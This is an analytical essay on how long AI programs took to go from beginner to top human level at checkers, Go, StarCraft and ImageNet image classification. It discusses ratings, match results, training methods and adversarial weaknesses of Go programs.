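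The computer that played Nealey by post could do about 250,000 additions a second. Chinook's machine in 1994 had 18 processors, each running at 150 million cycles a second, so it was very roughly ten thousand times faster. Chinook also used alpha-beta search with refinements that Schaeffer knew from chess. He had learned from two failed chess programs that fast search with little built-in knowledge of the game beat slower search with a lot of knowledge.

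Chinook's endgame databases show how much the amount achieved in a year of work can change. The team took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to compute the results of all positions with eight pieces or fewer, then stopped because solving the whole game was still too hard. When it restarted in 2001, it repeated that computation in a month.

If Truscott was right in 1985, a team with the resources of a leading chess program could have matched the best human by about then, and the crossing would have taken around 30 years. He was probably too optimistic, since Chinook had a strong team and newer computers and still lost narrowly to Tinsley in 1990 and 1992. A date in the late 1980s is more plausible, which would mean that more than twenty years of neglect delayed the end of the crossing by five to ten years.

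## Go: thirty years overall, and under two for the last stretch

Go programs had been moving up through the human range since at least 1987. In October 2015 one beat a professional player without a handicap for the first time, and in May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. Progress looks very sudden only if you count just the 19 months between those two wins.

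In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Beginners start at about 30 kyu, and the number falls as they improve. The next rank after 1 kyu is 1 dan, and dan numbers rise with skill, to about 7 dan for strong amateurs. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan.

One amateur rank equals about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places before the game begins. Professional ranks are closer together. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which charts public games between people and leading programs on computer-go.info, counts each professional rank as a third of a stone and puts a 1 dan professional at 6⅓ dan on the amateur scale and a 9 dan professional at 9 dan. On this scale, the human range in Go is 38 ranks wide. This is a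 rough measure, because national and online rating systems differ considerably and a stone may not represent the same difference in skill at every level.

### Where the thirty years come from

By Grace's dates, Go programs reached beginner level before 1987 and top human level in 2017, so the crossing took more than 30 years. The evidence for the start date is weak. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 for his thesis, and Grace didn't know how well it played. For later programs, she relied on a graph from her 2013 study. Its early points are informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and by contributors to a Go wiki. Fotland warned that the early data is poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

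If Zobrist's program already played like a beginner, the crossing took 49 years, the same as in chess. The true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 49. Games from 1997 suggest that programs were past beginner level well before 1987. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals from Taiwan each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, an 11-stone handicap. One of them won and two lost, which puts Handtalk at around 6 kyu. A program at 30 kyu in 1987 would have had to gain 24 ranks in ten years, about twice programs' later pace. But the first ranks are probably the easiest to gain, so this is weak evidence.

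The end date is much firmer. Grace's case for 2017 was that a new version of DeepMind's program AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke Jie had faced. Silver and Hassabis (2017) identify that earlier version as AlphaGo Master in *AlphaGo Zero*. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that Master also won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals in January 2017. If those players had had a 5% chance of winning each game, they would have lost all 60 only about one time in twenty. These games are better evidence than the 89 wins because they were played against people rather than another program.

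The crossing may have ended earlier still, in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. But a program exactly as strong as Lee would have a nearly 20% chance of winning at least four of five games, so the score alone doesn't show that AlphaGo was stronger. Using the earlier date would change the estimate by about a year.

### Three methods

Three methods carried programs up the ranks, one after another.

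| Method | Period | Rank at start | Rank at end | Ranks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written Go knowledge | 1987 or earlier to 2006 | 30 kyu or better | about 5 kyu | up to 25 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 to 2015 | about 5 kyu | 6 dan | 10 |
| Deep neural networks | October 2015 to May 2017 | 6 dan | above the best professionals | at least 3 |

The first Go programmers tried the same look-ahead search that worked in chess and checkers. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and games last about 150 moves instead of 80 (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). At its best, alpha-beta search reduces the number of moves to consider each turn to roughly its square root, which is about 6 for chess but still about 16 for Go.

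Scoring positions was an even bigger problem. A chess program can roughly judge who is ahead by counting pieces, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning in games, no scientist found hand-made rules of thumb that worked for Go. Faster processors hardly improved Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, as computer-go.info notes, while chess programs used them to search deeper. The figure of 5 kyu for the end of this phase comes from GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before 2006 and held that rank on the online server KGS.

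To choose a move, Monte Carlo tree search simulates thousands of games from the current position. It avoids the scoring problem by playing each game to the end, when anyone can count the territory. Each simulation has four steps.

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already tried, favouring those that have done well and those it has tried least.
2. When it reaches a position it hasn't examined, it adds that position to its records.
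3. It finishes the game from there with very quick, partly random moves.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move on the path.

When the search ends, the program plays the move it tried most often. It runs more simulations of good moves, so their records become more accurate and it searches deeper into the positions that follow them.

A formula sets the balance in the first step. In AlphaGo's version, the program picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of the simulations that used the move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where N is the number of times the program has tried the move and P is an advance guess at how likely a strong player is to choose it. A move with P = 0.4 that the program has tried 99 times gets a bonus proportional to 0.004. An untried move with P = 0.05 gets one proportional to 0.05, over twelve times as much, so the program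 will soon try it unless the other move has far better results.

This method also made use of faster hardware, because many processors can run simulations at once. By 2015 the best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan on KGS. Results against professionals were consistent with that rank. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, before AlphaGo, top professionals could give the top programs three stones and still win, and three stones below 9 dan is 6 dan.

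### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two deep neural networks. The policy network suggests moves. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from KGS. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in games left out of its training, compared with 44% for the best result from other research groups. DeepMind then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It was trained on another 30 million positions, each from a different game the program played against itself. During a search, AlphaGo used the policy network for the advance guesses P and averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

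Even without search, the policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2 dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11%.

More computing power also helped, but the neural networks mattered more. For its match against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. In their tests, Silver and colleagues rated this version at 3140 and a single-machine version at 2890. With its neural networks switched off, the single-machine version fell to 1457, below the 1929 of Crazy Stone, which also ran on one machine. The later AlphaGo Master needed far less hardware to play, running on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs.

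The ratings of successive versions rose very fast. DeepMind tied its scale to human ratings by fixing Fan Hui at 2908.

| Program | Date | Rating | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1929 | 6 dan on KGS |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3144 | beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | January to May 2017 | 4858 | beat professionals 60–0 and Ke Jie 3–0 |
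| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The two scales give different figures for how much of the human range the networks covered. On computer-go.info's scale, the distance from 6 dan to the best professionals is three ranks. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank to about 230 Elo points, and by that measure AlphaGo Lee was almost eight ranks above Crazy Stone. Games between programs probably exaggerate the difference, as they do in chess. The three-rank figure is the better guide to the human range because it is based partly on games in which professionals gave programs handicaps, though it could be too low.

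### Thirty years or six months

The same record gives a much shorter estimate if we start counting at AI's first win over a professional. AI beat Fan Hui, a weak professional ranked 2 dan, about five months before it beat Lee, a 9 dan and one of the best players in history.

Few people expected it. According to Silver and colleagues, experts had thought a win over a professional was at least ten years away. In January 2016, an expert in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) still ranked Deep Blue above AlphaGo because Deep Blue had beaten the best human at its game, though he thought superhuman Go was now within reach. In AFP's *Game over?* (2016), Lee told reporters he was confident of winning "at least this time". The blogger Scott Alexander is among those who changed their minds over Go.

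Both figures are right, but for different parts of the range. On the 38-rank scale, a 2 dan professional and a 9 dan professional are about 2⅓ ranks apart, or 6% of the range. Programs covered that distance in under 2% of the thirty years, around four times as fast as their average pace. Progress did accelerate, but much less than the contrast between thirty years and six months suggests, because most of that contrast comes from the choice of starting point.

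The five-month figure also slightly overstates AlphaGo's level in October 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui but lost two of the five informal ones, which allowed much less time per move, so its level was closer to his than 5–0 implies. DeepMind had also been developing the program before the match without outsiders knowing. Public results show when a company revealed a level of play, which can be months after its program reached it.

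### From beginner to champion in a day and a half

AlphaGo Zero, the version that beat AlphaGo Master, crossed the human range by itself. It began with random moves, used no human games, and learned only by playing against itself. For each position s, a single network gives move probabilities p and an expected result v. Tree search then uses the network to look ahead, and this produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

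l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises differences between the network's choice of moves and the search's, and the third penalises large parameters. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it was using the basic ideas of territory and influence. At 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. It went from beginner to better than AlphaGo Lee in about 33 hours. The version that beat AlphaGo Master came from a second run, with a larger network and 40 days of training.

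DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, was faster still. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it used nearly the same method for three games. In Go, it passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours of training and, when fully trained, beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. In chess, it passed the engine Stockfish after 4 hours, whereas earlier machines had needed about 49 years just to get from beginner to the level of the best human.

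The 33 hours and the thirty years aren't directly comparable, because training time depends on how many chips are used. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to surpass AlphaGo Lee and AlphaZero took 8, but the two networks had trained on about the same number of positions at those points. At a steady pace, AlphaGo Zero would have gone through 350,000 batches of 2,048 positions in 36 hours, or about 717 million positions. AlphaZero went through 165,000 batches of 4,096, or about 676 million. AlphaZero took only 8 hours because 5,000 TPUs were generating games for it, which would have taken one such chip more than four years.

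The programs also got far more practice than any person could. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, so it had played roughly 2.4 million by the time it passed AlphaGo Lee. A person playing five games a day would need over 1,300 years to play 2.4 million games.

The length of a training run doesn't include the time researchers spent inventing the method. AlphaGo Zero used the tree search of 2006 and a type of network that came from image recognition. Silver and colleagues found that this type of network added more than 600 Elo points over AlphaGo Lee's, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. They also tuned the search beforehand in a trial run. The 33 hours measure one use of the finished method. People took thirty years to find methods that could reach the top and to build computers that could run them.

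Training runs provide some evidence about the human range. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly through it, with no sign of a barrier at professional level, and no one had to add a new idea partway. Once a method can learn the whole range, a program can cross it within days. The date of the crossing then depends mainly on when someone finds such a method and can afford to run it.

### Programs that beat champions and lose to strange play

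Later Go programs are much stronger than people in ordinary games. ELF OpenGo, another program that learned from self-play, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and the open-source program KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. It beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo is superhuman.

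The opponent is a bad Go player, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by steering the game into unusual positions in which KataGo misjudges the safety of a large group of stones. Human experts learned the technique and used it without a computer's help to beat several top programs consistently. Letting KataGo search longer reduced the problem, but the opponent still won 72% of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Wang and colleagues also describe another team's work, in which a specially trained opponent won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero that played at a level comparable to a top professional's.

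KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of such positions to its training. The new versions defended well against the original attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others, and found that new opponents could defeat all three.

- Against a KataGo version from December 2023, trained on the known positions, one new opponent won 91% of its games with a different trick.
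- The researchers put another version through nine rounds of attack and defence. It then beat almost all the earlier attackers, but a fresh one won 81% of its games, after less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.
- A program with a different type of neural network, which the researchers trained to professional level, had the same weakness.

The repairs helped somewhat. Attackers generally won less often when the repaired programs searched more, and one defended program was harder to attack at high search levels than the original KataGo. But the programs still made mistakes that people easily avoid, and most successful attacks were variations on the first one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it handles badly.

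These results weaken Grace's argument from the 89 wins in 100 games, which assumes that an advantage over another program carries over to games against people. Wang and colleagues' opponent program is an exception, because it loses to amateurs even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The argument is still plausible for AlphaGo Zero, which trained against itself and not against Master, and the 60 wins over professionals independently support the same date.

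They also mean that "superhuman" needs a qualification. Machines passed the best human in 2016 or 2017 in ordinary play, against people who hadn't studied the program's weaknesses. But the strong Go programs in these tests had not passed the best human if they must also hold up against an expert who knows those weaknesses. Unlike checkers, which was solved in 2007, Go remains unsolved, so no program is guaranteed to avoid such defeats.

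## StarCraft: an end point that depends on the rules

AI Impacts estimates that machines took about 21 years to go from beginner to "high professional" level at StarCraft, a science-fiction war game. The estimate ends in December 2018, when AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0. But AlphaStar could watch the whole map at once and act faster in battle than a person can. No published test has yet shown a program matching the best human under limits closer to a human player's.

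Each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Both players give orders continually instead of taking turns, and a professional gives hundreds a minute. Players see only what their own units can see, so they have to send scouts to find out what the other side is building. No single strategy is best, because every kind of army is weak against some other kind. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) estimates that a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 legal moves in Go.

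### Where the 21 years come from

The start date is 1998, when StarCraft and its expansion, Brood War, came out. Korzekwa concluded from conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, or bots, that it had been possible since then to write one that beat a new player without cheating, but he didn't name an example. A crossing should start with a program that someone actually built, and regular competitions between bots began only in 2010, a year after programmers got a software interface for Brood War. If nobody had built a bot that could beat a new player fairly before 2010, the crossing took eight or nine years.

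The start and end dates also come from different games. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, which came out in 2010 and which Brood War bots can't play. In StarCraft II alone, the crossing can't have started before 2010, but it probably started soon after, since the game includes computer opponents. DeepMind put the strongest one that doesn't cheat at around gold level, the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues. The crossing would then have taken about eight years.

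If we count only Brood War, the crossing has started but not finished. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues wrote in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that no earlier StarCraft bot had beaten a professional, or even a strong casual player.

The arithmetic also has a smaller problem, since 1998 to 2018 is 20 years. The difference may be rounding, because the original game came out in March 1998, almost 21 years before the match. But Korzekwa's text counts from Brood War, which came out late that year.

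AI Impacts' table labels the interval "beginner to superhuman", but its text correctly uses "high professional". AlphaStar's opponent, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. The best player was probably Joona "Serral" Sotala, who had won the world championship the month before the match, as PC Gamer reported in *Serral becomes first non-Korean to win StarCraft 2's biggest prize*.

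### The matches of December 2018

AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December and MaNa 5–0 a week later. StarCraft II has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each with its own units. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar only for Protoss against Protoss on a single map. MaNa specialises in Protoss, but TLO normally plays Zerg, so he was not playing his usual race.

A player exactly as good as MaNa would beat him 5–0 only about one time in 32, so the score is fairly strong evidence that AlphaStar was better under those conditions. However, MaNa faced a different version of the program in each game, so he had little chance to learn and exploit one opponent's habits.

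AlphaStar had an advantage over human players because it received a list of every visible unit on the map. A person sees about one screenful at a time and has to move the game's camera to look elsewhere. Like a human player, AlphaStar could not see the opponent's hidden units. OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 had no camera limit either.

Its other advantage was speed, which players measure in actions per minute (APM). AlphaStar averaged 277 APM, fewer than MaNa's 390, and DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's.

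Korzekwa looked at what the two players did in their fastest five seconds. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 APM and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa peaked early, mostly by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar peaked in battle, using precise commands to pick off vulnerable enemy units and move its own out of danger.

Korzekwa then checked 15 replays of matches between professionals. The players' peaks during combat were mostly between 200 and 350 APM, and he couldn't confirm that anyone had exceeded 450 with useful combat orders. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its five wins over MaNa. Korzekwa isn't an expert player and judged by eye which moments counted as combat, but the gap is large enough that some errors wouldn't eliminate it.

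Speed therefore probably mattered a great deal, but it can't be the whole explanation. Many older bots performed thousands or tens of thousands of actions a minute and still lost to good amateurs. AlphaStar was much slower than those bots, so it must also have made much better decisions.

When DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, MaNa played a live game against a new version that had to move a camera. He won by exploiting an obvious failure in how it managed its units. DeepMind's internal ratings had placed this version well above both professionals, another sign that games between programs can be a poor guide to games against people. The loss doesn't show how much the camera mattered, because the new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa. Earlier versions with about seven days of training had lost 94% of their games against the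 versions that beat him.

### AlphaStar on the public ladder

Later in 2019 DeepMind entered a new version of AlphaStar in Battle.net, the official online system that matches players of similar strength. It could play all three races and had to view the map through the in-game camera. DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. Its reactions were delayed by about 110 milliseconds, and it observed the game every 370 milliseconds on average.

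According to a DeepMind post from October 2019, also titled *AlphaStar*, one of these actions could count as up to three on the game's own APM counter, so the speed limit allowed bursts of up to 792 APM. That is well above anything Korzekwa had found people doing in combat. In practice, AlphaStar was usually slower than people. It averaged 200 to 259 APM, depending on the race, while human players averaged 234 to 317. In the ladder replays Korzekwa examined, it peaked at 380 APM, outside combat.

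TLO helped design the limits and thought they made the games feel fair, but he also co-wrote the paper. AlphaStar kept some smaller advantages. For example, it could read the armour upgrades of any enemy unit in view, which a person has to work out or remember.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games, and then improved it in a "league" of competing versions. A program that practises only against its latest self can cycle through the same strategies, like a player switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The league avoided this by keeping old versions as opponents and adding "exploiters", programs trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

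Imitation alone produced a program better than 84% of ranked players. After 27 days in the league it was in the top 0.5%, and after 44 days in the top 0.15%, averaged across the three races.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar depended heavily on human games. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues trained one version without them. It scored 149 Elo points above a bot that does nothing, while the game's "very easy" opponent scored 418 and the version that made full use of human games scored 1,540.

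The final version played 30 ladder games with each race, or 90 in all. It reached Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region, with every race. It was rated above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe, so up to about 180 people could have been rated higher.

TLO's own rating was 6,336. The formula that Vinyals and colleagues used gives a player's chance of winning a game as Φ(d/568), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It implies the following chances against TLO:

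| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Chance of beating TLO in one game |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

These figures are rough, because a rating based on 30 games can easily be wrong by more than 100 points. But they suggest AlphaStar would be a slight underdog against TLO even with its best race, and TLO wasn't the best player in the world.

AlphaStar's ladder results may also overstate its strength. It played anonymously, so opponents couldn't prepare for it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't measured how well it would do against people who played it repeatedly. MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses. In the replays Korzekwa examined, it sometimes trapped itself in its own base with its buildings, or kept to a plan that was clearly failing. Go programs that are stronger than any human in ordinary play have lost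 to people who learned their weaknesses, and AlphaStar was weaker than the best humans even when opponents couldn't prepare for it.

### Programs since AlphaStar

The best results against people since then come from two teams in China, and both used looser conditions than the 2019 ladder games. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes StarCraft Commander, which plays only Terran. It beat two top professionals 2–0 each in a live event, with a set-up similar to AlphaStar's 2018 matches. Four straight wins is impressive, but a player only as strong as those professionals would win all four about one time in sixteen.

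*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a Tencent program that plays only Zerg and trained on a single map. The program beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1. Its average and peak APM were lower than AlphaStar's when playing Zerg, but it didn't have to use a camera.

Recent work mostly uses language models, which choose actions from a written description of the game and are much weaker than earlier programs. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tests its agent against the game's computer opponents at levels 5 and 6. For *AVA* (2025), seven people of varying experience rated how human-like an agent's decisions were, which doesn't show how well it would play against them.

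*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) combined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which set goals and spending priorities, with a faster model that chose individual actions. The pair won both of its games against level 7, the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat, then lost its only game against level 8, which can see more than a player normally would. DeepMind rated level 7 at around gold, and AlphaStar beat it in 95% of games after learning only to imitate people. The pair was also poor at controlling individual units, winning only 7 of 105 small battles in a separate test, even though the game waited while the models chose their orders.

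These results show that even a leading general-purpose model of 2026 can't yet match AlphaStar. The models had no training on StarCraft, though, so the results don't show that a specialised program would stop at gold level.

### The crossing time under each set of rules

The crossing time for StarCraft depends on the rules, the human level and the start date. The table gives crossing times measured from 1998, AI Impacts' start date, and from 2010, the earliest possible start date for StarCraft II.

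| Rules | Human level | First shown | Years from 1998 | Years from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map in view, very fast bursts, one race and map | Strong professional | December 2018 | 20–21 | about 8 |
| Camera and stricter speed limit, all three races | Grandmaster | 2019 | about 21 | about 9 |
| Whole map in view, very fast bursts | Best human | Not yet shown | – | – |
| Camera and stricter speed limit | Best human | Not yet shown | – | – |
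| Screen image only, human speed | Best human | Not yet shown | – | – |

The crossing ends only when a program matches the best human, so AI Impacts' figure of 21 years is the time to a lower level. If the best human is still ahead under the camera rules, the crossing has lasted 28 years so far if it began in 1998, or 16 if it began in 2010. A few exhibition wins over a champion wouldn't end it, just as Deep Blue's wins didn't end the crossing in chess.

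Many people expected AI to beat the best players soon, even under the strictest rules. In early 2019 Korzekwa asked friends and colleagues when a program would be clearly better than the best humans while seeing only the screen and acting at human speed. The median of the 20 usable answers was two years. In a 2016 survey of AI experts, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2021 a program using only video of the screen would beat top players at least half the time. AlphaStar meets neither description because it reads lists of units instead of the screen, and no later published system appears to meet either.

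It is unclear how much of the delay comes from difficulty and how much from lack of effort. StarCraft Commander used at most about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation, and Tencent's system generated practice games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. As with checkers after Samuel, the crossing may still be incomplete partly because few people have seriously tried to finish it.

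## Image classification: three years on one benchmark

AI Impacts estimates that machines took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from untrained to trained human performance at labelling photographs. This is far shorter than its estimates for board games and StarCraft. Very few people took the photograph-labelling test, and the estimate depends mostly on who they were, whereas the StarCraft estimate depended mostly on the rules.

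### The contest

ImageNet contains about 14 million photographs sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest that used 1,000 of the categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Entrants trained their programs on more than a million labelled photographs and then ran them on new ones.

Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program can't determine from the picture which of the two is the official label, so entrants got five guesses per photograph. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the official label.

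The best results up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AI Impacts starts the crossing with AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto. AlexNet was the first entrant with an error rate below 19%, the median for the five acquaintances who served as beginners. AI Impacts gives AlexNet's error rate as 15.3%, which comes from a version trained with extra data, but the ordinary version also beat the beginners' median, at 16.4%.

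The crossing ends when a program beats the better of two trained annotators, who had an error of 5.1%. For this endpoint, AI Impacts uses the 4.5% error reported in a December 2015 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, published by the same team in February 2015, had already claimed to beat the annotator, but warned that this didn't make machine vision better than human vision in general. The annotator labelled only 1,500 photographs, so the annotator's true error could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 6%. The single ResNet network that scored 4.5% therefore might not have been better than the annotator. The winning contest entry, which combined several such networks and had an error of 3.57%, almost certainly was better.

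Progress was much slower before AlexNet, with the best error falling by only 2.4 percentage points between the first two contests. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that AlexNet was worth three extra years of progress at that rate, or four to six assuming that errors get harder to remove as they become rarer. At the old pace, programs would have needed about six years to get from 19% to 5.1%, or about fifteen if the error had kept falling by the same proportion each year. Two contests are too few for a real forecast, but they suggest that the crossing was quick partly because it began with a much better method.

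Interest also grew, with 24 teams entering the contest in 2013, more than in the previous three contests combined, and 36 in 2014. Many teams worked on ImageNet for almost the whole time AI took to cross the human range, whereas almost nobody worked on checkers for decades.

AI Impacts also reports that programs spent more than 14 years below beginner level, which would make the human range look like a small part of the history. That count starts with LeNet, a network from 1998, but nobody could have attempted this test before ImageNet came out in 2009. On the contest itself, programs took two years to reach the level of the median acquaintance.

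### Other people, other crossing times

The three-year figure depends on one choice of beginner and one choice of expert. The table shows the crossing time for other choices, measured from the first contest whose winner beat the beginner to the first whose winner beat the expert.

| Beginner | Ends at second annotator, 12.0% error (2013) | Ends at better annotator, 5.1% (2015) | Ends at both combined, 2.4% (2017) |
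|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest acquaintance, 26% error (2011) | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Median acquaintance, 19% (2012) | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
| Strongest acquaintance, 11% (2014) | none | 1 year | 3 years |

One cell has no crossing time because the strongest acquaintance, who had no training, did slightly better than the second annotator, who had some. The two took the test under different conditions, and the annotator labelled only 258 photographs, so this doesn't prove that the acquaintance was better. It does show that the gap between an "untrained" person and a "trained" one is small here. Some of the dates also depend on small margins. The 2011 winner beat the weakest acquaintance by 0.2 points, and the 2013 winner fell 0.7 points short of the strongest.

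The annotators differed mainly in how much they had practised. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the better one practised on 500 photographs and the other on 100. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

The 2.4% figure is the least realistic. It comes from 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, and counts a photograph as correct if either annotator got it right, so together they had up to ten guesses per photograph, while a program had five. Only five of the photographs were missed by both, and Russakovsky and colleagues thought two of those had the wrong official label.

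### Better labels and better-trained people

Allowing a program five guesses per image can make a hard question easy. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five and be sure of a point. Allowing only one guess can be too strict, because it penalises a correct answer that differs from the official label.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tried to fix both problems in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They allowed one guess but accepted any label that correctly described something in the photograph. To determine the correct labels, three of them checked every distinct answer that 72 programs gave for about 40,000 photographs, more than 180,000 answers.

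Five of the researchers then trained for about two months. They practised on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, wrote a guide to telling similar categories apart, and consulted a dog expert. In the test, each labelled 2,000 photographs, half from the original ImageNet collection and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers had gathered in nearly the same way.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only |
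|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% | 97.0–99.1% |
| Best program tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% |

By this measure, machines had not passed trained people in 2015. Shankar and colleagues found that all five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the early 2015 programs that prompted the first claims of superhuman accuracy. They describe the newest programs of 2020 as on par with their best labeller. That seems generous to the programs, because the labeller beat the best one tested by almost two points, and a statistical test on the same photographs suggests the difference was probably not due to chance (p = 0.037).

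The people had an advantage because they had helped decide which answers were acceptable. Three of them had also seen the test photographs before, though they waited six months before being tested to reduce the chance of remembering them. The other two had not seen the photographs, and both still scored at least as well as the best program.

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a later program, a large Google network, did better, scoring 96.3% on the part of ImageNet that Shankar's team had relabelled. A panel of five then reviewed all 676 of its apparent mistakes and judged that 298 were correct, unclear or due to a bad label, which raised the score to 97.9%. That is slightly above the best labeller's 97.3%, but the panel reviewed only the program's mistakes, and people's scores might also rise after such a review.

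On the corrected labels, the crossing ended around 2020 to 2022 instead of 2015, so it took eight to ten years if it began with AlexNet. The start date is less certain than it was on the original labels, because nobody tested beginners under the new scoring.

The crossing would end later still on ImageNetV2, where the best program of 2020 scored below all five people. The people did about equally well on the original photographs and the new ones, but the program scored almost six points lower on the new ones, so some of its skill evidently applied only to the original collection.

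People and programs also make different mistakes. Of the ten photographs that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Vasudevan's panel reviewed the Google network's remaining mistakes and judged that about 40% would be obvious to a person, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

### Comparisons from 2026

The labels changed again when Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the standard validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs had more than one correct label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

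These errors may have inflated the scores of the programs that won the contest. A program trained on ImageNet's labels can learn the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, in a way that a person with a few hundred practice photographs can't. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet, scored 91.3% on the old labels and almost the same on the new ones. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on the old labels and 77.6% on the new ones. On photographs whose one correct label differed from the original, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. Part of the contest winners' lead over the annotator with the 5.1% error rate may therefore have come from familiarity with the data.

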